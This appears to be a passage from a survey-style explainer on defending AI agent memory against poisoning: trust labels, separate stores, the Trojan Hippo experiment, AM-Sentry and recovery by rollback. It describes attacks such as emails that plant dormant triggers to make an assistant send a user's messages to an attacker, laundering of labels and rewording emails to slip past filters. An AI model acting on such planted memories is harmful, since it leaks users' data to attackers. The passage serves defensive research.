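| Verified forgetting | Show by testing that deleted content rarely reappears |

Existing defences cover these unevenly. Many work within a single session, and the largest group, which includes A-MemGuard and RobustRAG, acts at retrieval. The survey also finds gaps in how researchers test prevention, containment and recovery together over many sessions.

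It states the requirements as conditions a tester can check. For write authorisation, every record *m* in memory must satisfy

source(*m*) is known, and auth(source(*m*), *m*, *t*) = 1,

where *t* is the time of the write and auth is 1 if the system has authenticated the source and its policy allows the write. If the policy lets any sender's email create notes, the stranger's note passes. A record that passes can also be false, so the agent needs a further check before acting on it.

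A stricter policy can require human review. In VerificAgent, a system the survey describes, people review candidate memories before the agent may use them. Asking users about every note would soon cause confirmation fatigue. Users can also judge some notes better than others. They know whether they like quiet hotel rooms, but they may not know whether their accountant has changed address.

### Labels that survive rewriting

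Louck's design, TMA-NM, labels each record by the channel it arrived on and ignores any self-description in the text. The labels run from untrusted, through the agent's own notes, up to trusted tools and the user. A note the agent derives from untrusted text stays untrusted, however the agent words it. A tool's output gets the lowest label among the inputs the agent passed to the tool.

Let *D*(*x*) be the label a defence gives to a record *x*, and let *τ* be any series of laundering steps. Louck calls a defence *malleable* if, for some record,

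*D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*),

which means that an attacker can raise a record's label without the consent of the user or any trusted source. TMA-NM aims to rule this out.

Before a consequential action, TMA-NM checks the source of the value that matters most for security, such as the recipient of a payment. When that value came from an untrusted record, the agent can proceed only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that exact action. An authorisation works once, and changing the recipient cancels it. Ten planted notes about the accountant's new address would not count as confirmation, because none comes from a trusted source.

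In tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against other kinds of defence and never against TMA-NM. Louck designed both the defence and the benchmark, and wrote the versions of the rival defences used in the tests. A program also checked all 3,270 states that a small formal model of the system can reach, and found none in which an untrusted record triggered an action without the required approval. The formal model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and the extension to larger memories relies partly on an argument worked out by hand.

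The guarantee depends on correct labels. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, its output gets a trusted label, so TMA-NM requires two independent sources. TMA-NM also lets untrusted notes influence answers, as long as the agent shows where the notes came from.

*MemLineage* also keeps each record's label across sessions and rewriting. But Louck counts it among the defences that laundering can defeat, because a paraphrase can break the recorded link between a note and its source. According to the survey, *MemLineage*'s guarantee holds only while its estimate of how strongly the source influenced the note stays above a threshold. A system can avoid such estimates by treating everything the model has read in a session as a source of every note it writes, but this labels many harmless notes untrusted.

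### Separate stores

A developer can also keep records from different sources in different stores. The survey cites tests with simulated users in which a shared memory returned one user's records to another. Giving each user a separate store prevented this, and so did checking who owned each record.

The same idea can apply within one user's memory. An assistant could keep what the user has said in one store and what it learned from emails in another, and open the second only when a request needs it. This separation matters most for agents that load their whole memory at the start of every session. If such an agent also enforces labels, one note from an email could make every later session untrusted. Separation does not help with a tax question that depends on old emails, because the assistant has to open the store that contains the stranger's note.

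Some systems keep a single store and rank records from untrusted sources lower. According to the survey, this can restore accuracy after an attack, but a strong penalty also pushes out legitimate evidence.

### The Trojan Hippo experiment

Piet and colleagues tested four memory defences on a simulated email assistant. The attacker can only send the user an email. Its payload stays inactive in memory until the user discusses one of five sensitive subjects, such as tax, and is then meant to make the assistant email the user's message to the attacker. The attacker knows the assistant's instructions, tools and memory system but not the model's parameters, and gets no sign of success until stolen data arrives.

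The assistant used one of four memory systems at a time:

- *Explicit notes:* the assistant saves notes with a tool, and every note goes into every prompt.
- *Mem0:* a separate LLM extracts facts from each conversation, and the assistant retrieves the ten most relevant.
- *RAG:* the system cuts past conversations into pieces of 512 characters and retrieves the eight most relevant.
- *Full history:* past conversations stay in the prompt until they no longer fit, and the oldest text drops out first.

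The researchers ran a new evolutionary search for each combination of subject, memory system and defence. They tested each variant of the email on a fresh copy of the assistant, then tried the best variant on four new cases with different names and wording.

The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of test cases in which the attacker received the user's message after 100 intervening ordinary sessions. Each cell gives the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, then for GPT-5-mini.

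| Defence | Explicit notes | Mem0 | RAG | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85%, 15% | 80%, 85% | 85%, 80% | 100%, 60% |
| Store only the user's messages | Not possible | 10%, 0% | 5%, 0% | 5%, 0% |
| No writes after reading mail | 0%, 0% | 5%, 0% | 5%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Limit records to 80 characters | 85%, 0% | 20%, 0% | 30%, 15% | Not possible |
| Label records and block sending | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

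Without a defence, the worst rate was 100% for Gemini and 85% for GPT-5-mini. With a defence, the rate was 5% or lower in 23 of the 28 combinations, and four of the five exceptions involved the length limit.

These percentages are rough because each rests on only 20 cases, so one case changes the rate by five percentage points. When Piet and colleagues shuffled the 100 ordinary sessions and repeated the attack 20 times, the rates had standard deviations of 43 percentage points for RAG and 33 for full history. Emails optimised for GPT-5-mini also worked unchanged on the larger GPT-5 in 70% of cases with RAG, but in none with Mem0. Optimising the emails for GPT-5 itself would probably have worked better, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

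### How the four defences work

*Storing only the user's messages* keeps a stranger's words out of memory because the system discards the assistant's replies and tool output. It doesn't work with explicit notes, because the assistant writes them and an email can influence what it writes.

*Refusing writes after reading mail* is a cruder design. Once the assistant has opened or searched the mailbox, it saves nothing more to memory in that session, no matter who supplied the information.

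Neither of these defences stopped every attack with Gemini. A likely reason is that the malicious email stayed in the mailbox, where the assistant could read it again. Even an assistant with no memory leaked the user's message in 5% of cases.

*Limiting records to 80 characters* is meant to separate the trigger from the payload or cut the payload off. An attacker can respond by writing a shorter payload, and the search found ones that left Gemini's rate with explicit notes at 85%.

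*Labelling records and blocking sending* lets a poisoned note into memory but limits what a session can do after retrieving it. This is information-flow control with only two labels, tainted and untainted. A session starts untainted and becomes permanently tainted when the assistant reads mail or retrieves a tainted record. Every new record gets the session's current label, and software outside the model blocks all sending from a tainted session.

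This provably works. The assistant wrote the poisoned note after reading mail, so the note is tainted. To follow the note's instruction later, the assistant has to retrieve the note, which taints the new session, and a tainted session can't send anything. As with CaMeL, rewording the email does not help the attacker.

The proof covers only sending data, so a poisoned note can still make the assistant tell the user a false address. The proof also assumes that the developer has listed every tool that reads outside text or sends data. For agents that share a memory, Ahad and colleagues also proposed controlling the flow of data across sessions.

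### Which tasks each defence breaks

Piet and colleagues tested the assistant on seven kinds of task without an attack. The table shows the share of tasks it completed with Gemini 3.1 Pro and RAG.

| Task | No defence | User's messages only | No writes after mail | 80 characters | Block sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall something the user said | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall it after a very long history | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
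| Recall the assistant's own earlier advice | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Reply to an email with text the user dictates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a fact from an earlier session to a reply | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Recall a fact from a session that involved the mailbox | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Send an email using such a fact | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

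Each defence except the length limit does nearly all of its damage in one or two kinds of task. An average hides this. Blocking all sending still leaves an average of 71%, although the assistant can no longer answer a single email after reading it. Piet and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean,

*H* = *n* / Σᵢ (1/*u*ᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is the completion rate for task *i* and *n* is the number of tasks. It falls to zero if any task fails completely. Storing only the user's messages gives an average of 89% and a harmonic mean of 70%.

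Piet and colleagues expected the sending block to break replies that use a fact from an earlier session, since the assistant has to read the email first, but the table shows that the score for these replies stayed at 100%. Perhaps the assistant didn't always open the mailbox in the test tasks.

The best choice depends on what people use the assistant for. Piet and colleagues propose weights for different types of user, though they had no data on real users. Under these weights, for someone who mainly asks the assistant to remember things, it would complete about 91% of tasks if it writes nothing after reading mail, 90% if it blocks sending, and 87% if it stores only the user's messages. For someone who mainly handles email, the figures are 72%, 72% and 90%.

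The last figure probably overstates how well the rule of storing only the user's messages works. The rule did not lower scores on the benchmark's mailbox tasks, which suggests that those tasks depend on facts the user stated during the session, such as a budget. The rule would lose any fact that appears only in an email.

### Scoring the source along with the content

Some designs treat a memory's source as one consideration among several. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) presents one such design, AM-Sentry, after showing that an email or calendar invitation can plant a false memory. In one example, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. Across five memory agents and four models, the agents stored about 98% of such attacks, and about 60% later changed what the agent did.

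When these messages were worded politely, the injection filter DataFilter caught none of them. Another filter, PromptArmor, caught 6%, compared with 85% of versions that gave direct orders.

AM-Sentry has an LLM score each candidate record, then applies fixed formulas to decide whether to store it. The middle of its three policies uses four scores between 0 and 1: *o* for how identifiable the origin is, *r* for reliability, *t* for the type of content and *u* for usefulness. It stores the record if

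0.6*u* + 0.4*r* > 0.4 and *t* · (1 − *o*) < 0.6.

The type score is 1 for an instruction but only 0.1 for contact information. A false new address from an unknown sender therefore gets a danger score of at most 0.1, far below the limit. If the LLM rates the address as essential but unreliable, its usefulness score is 0.6 and the agent stores it. The formula therefore does not detect the attack in the example.

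The strictest policy has the LLM answer seven questions about each record and rejects any record the LLM considers likely to cause harm. A weighted score then combines the answers to the other six, and a second LLM checks whether the record has manipulated the first. A record from a completely untrusted source can still pass the formula, because it scores 0.7 if it does perfectly on everything else, and the threshold is 0.4.

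The policy still did well in tests. On three of the four models, agents stored an average of only 15% of the malicious records. Agents on the small Llama model, which struggled with the questions, stored 77%. Torres and colleagues also added a screen that examines records again at retrieval. With both the policy and the screen, the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour averaged below 12% on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama.

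With the defence, one of the agents gave answers about a simulated work week that matched the reference slightly less well, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defence doesn't need to ban mail or sending, because an LLM decides case by case. But Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did know could rewrite an email until the LLM scored it as harmless, which is how others have broken filters and auditors.

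### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Most of an agent's traffic is harmless, so a defence's drawbacks in ordinary use matter a great deal. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured them using Mem0 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 255 questions about five long conversations that contained no attacks. Each test ran three times.

| Defence | Extra tokens | Legitimate items blocked |
|---|---|---|
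| Search for known injection phrases | 0% | 0% of messages |
| Store only messages from the user | 0% | 0% of messages |
| LLM check before storage | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| LLM check at retrieval | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |
| All four together | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of retrieved memories |

None of the defences measurably reduced answer accuracy. The margin of error was 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points for the check at retrieval, but about two-thirds of that loss came from running the defended agent on a different model.

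Accuracy also understates the damage. The check at retrieval withheld at least one memory in 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, only two had content that justified withholding them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a right answer into a wrong one only three times. The check received each memory without the question or the original conversation, and Bhowmik suggests supplying both.

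The zero for storing only the user's messages means little. The conversations had no record of who said what to the agent, so the software treated every message as the user's and the rule never applied. They also contained no email, so they can't be used to measure what the assistant loses by distrusting it. In the Trojan Hippo tests, where the rule did apply, the assistant forgot most of its own earlier advice.

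### Finding and removing a poisoned record

If a poisoned record gets in anyway, somebody has to find it and remove everything derived from it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores with every record which agent created it, through which interface, how far the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. An investigator can then retrieve everything a compromised agent wrote.

Deleting the original record may not be enough. The survey describes a study of agents that learn new skills from old ones, in which removing the harmful skills restored little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

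A system that deletes every descendant can lose a lot of legitimate memory. LinEra, another system in the survey, records everything in the LLM's context when it wrote a memory, and deleting any of those sources makes the memory unreadable. Deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73% of the derived memories when the LLM had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four messages at a time. An agent that writes each note from a small piece of text therefore loses much less memory when sources are deleted.

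Rollback restores an earlier copy of the whole memory. The survey requires the restored memory to satisfy

restored memory = *P*(memory at the earlier time),

where *P* applies all deletions and access restrictions made since. Without *P*, a rollback could bring back a medical note that the user had deleted. If the stranger's email arrived in March and nobody noticed until June, going back to March also discards three months of legitimate notes. A more selective method traces which memories and actions depended on the bad record and recomputes only those. According to the survey, this makes recovery faster and cheaper, but the fault sometimes returns.

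None of these methods can get back a tax return that the assistant has already sent. The owner also has to notice the problem, and Piet and colleagues point out that many memory systems don't let users see what is stored.

### A hotel preference from a confirmation email

Suppose a hotel's booking confirmation email mentions that the guest prefers a quiet room on a high floor. The user never told the assistant this. A month later, the user asks the assistant to write to a hotel in Lisbon, at an address the user supplies, and request the usual kind of room. Each design's rules give the following results.

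| Design | Does it keep the preference? | Can the assistant send the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Store only the user's messages | No | Only if the user states the preference |
| No writes after reading mail | No | Only if the user states the preference |
| Limit records to 80 characters | Yes | Yes |
| Label records and block sending | Yes, as tainted | No, the user has to send it |
| TMA-NM | Yes, as untrusted | Yes, if the recipient is the value it checks |
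| AM-Sentry's middle policy | Probably | Probably |

The two rules that lose the preference differ if the user reacts to the email. If the user says "yes, I always want a high floor" while the assistant has the mailbox open, the rule that stores only the user's messages keeps the remark. The rule against writing to memory after reading mail discards it, so the user has to repeat it in another session.

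The length limit keeps the preference because it is short, but it would also keep a short note with a false address for the accountant. AM-Sentry's middle policy gives a preference a type score of 0.5, so it would rate the hotel's remark as more dangerous than the stranger's new address.

Under the sending block, the assistant can still use the preference in conversation to remind the user about quiet rooms. It can't send the request, even though the user chose the recipient and a preference for high floors is unlikely to do harm. TMA-NM can allow the message because the untrusted note affects only its text. If the hotel's email had instead contained a claim that the user always books with a particular agency, and the assistant tried to pay that agency, the note would determine who receives the money. TMA-NM would then require two trusted confirmations or the user's approval.

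An assistant could also ask, "The hotel's email says you like high floors. Should I remember that?" The user can answer from their own knowledge, and the system can then store the preference as the user's statement. To confirm the accountant's new address, the user would first have to call the accountant.
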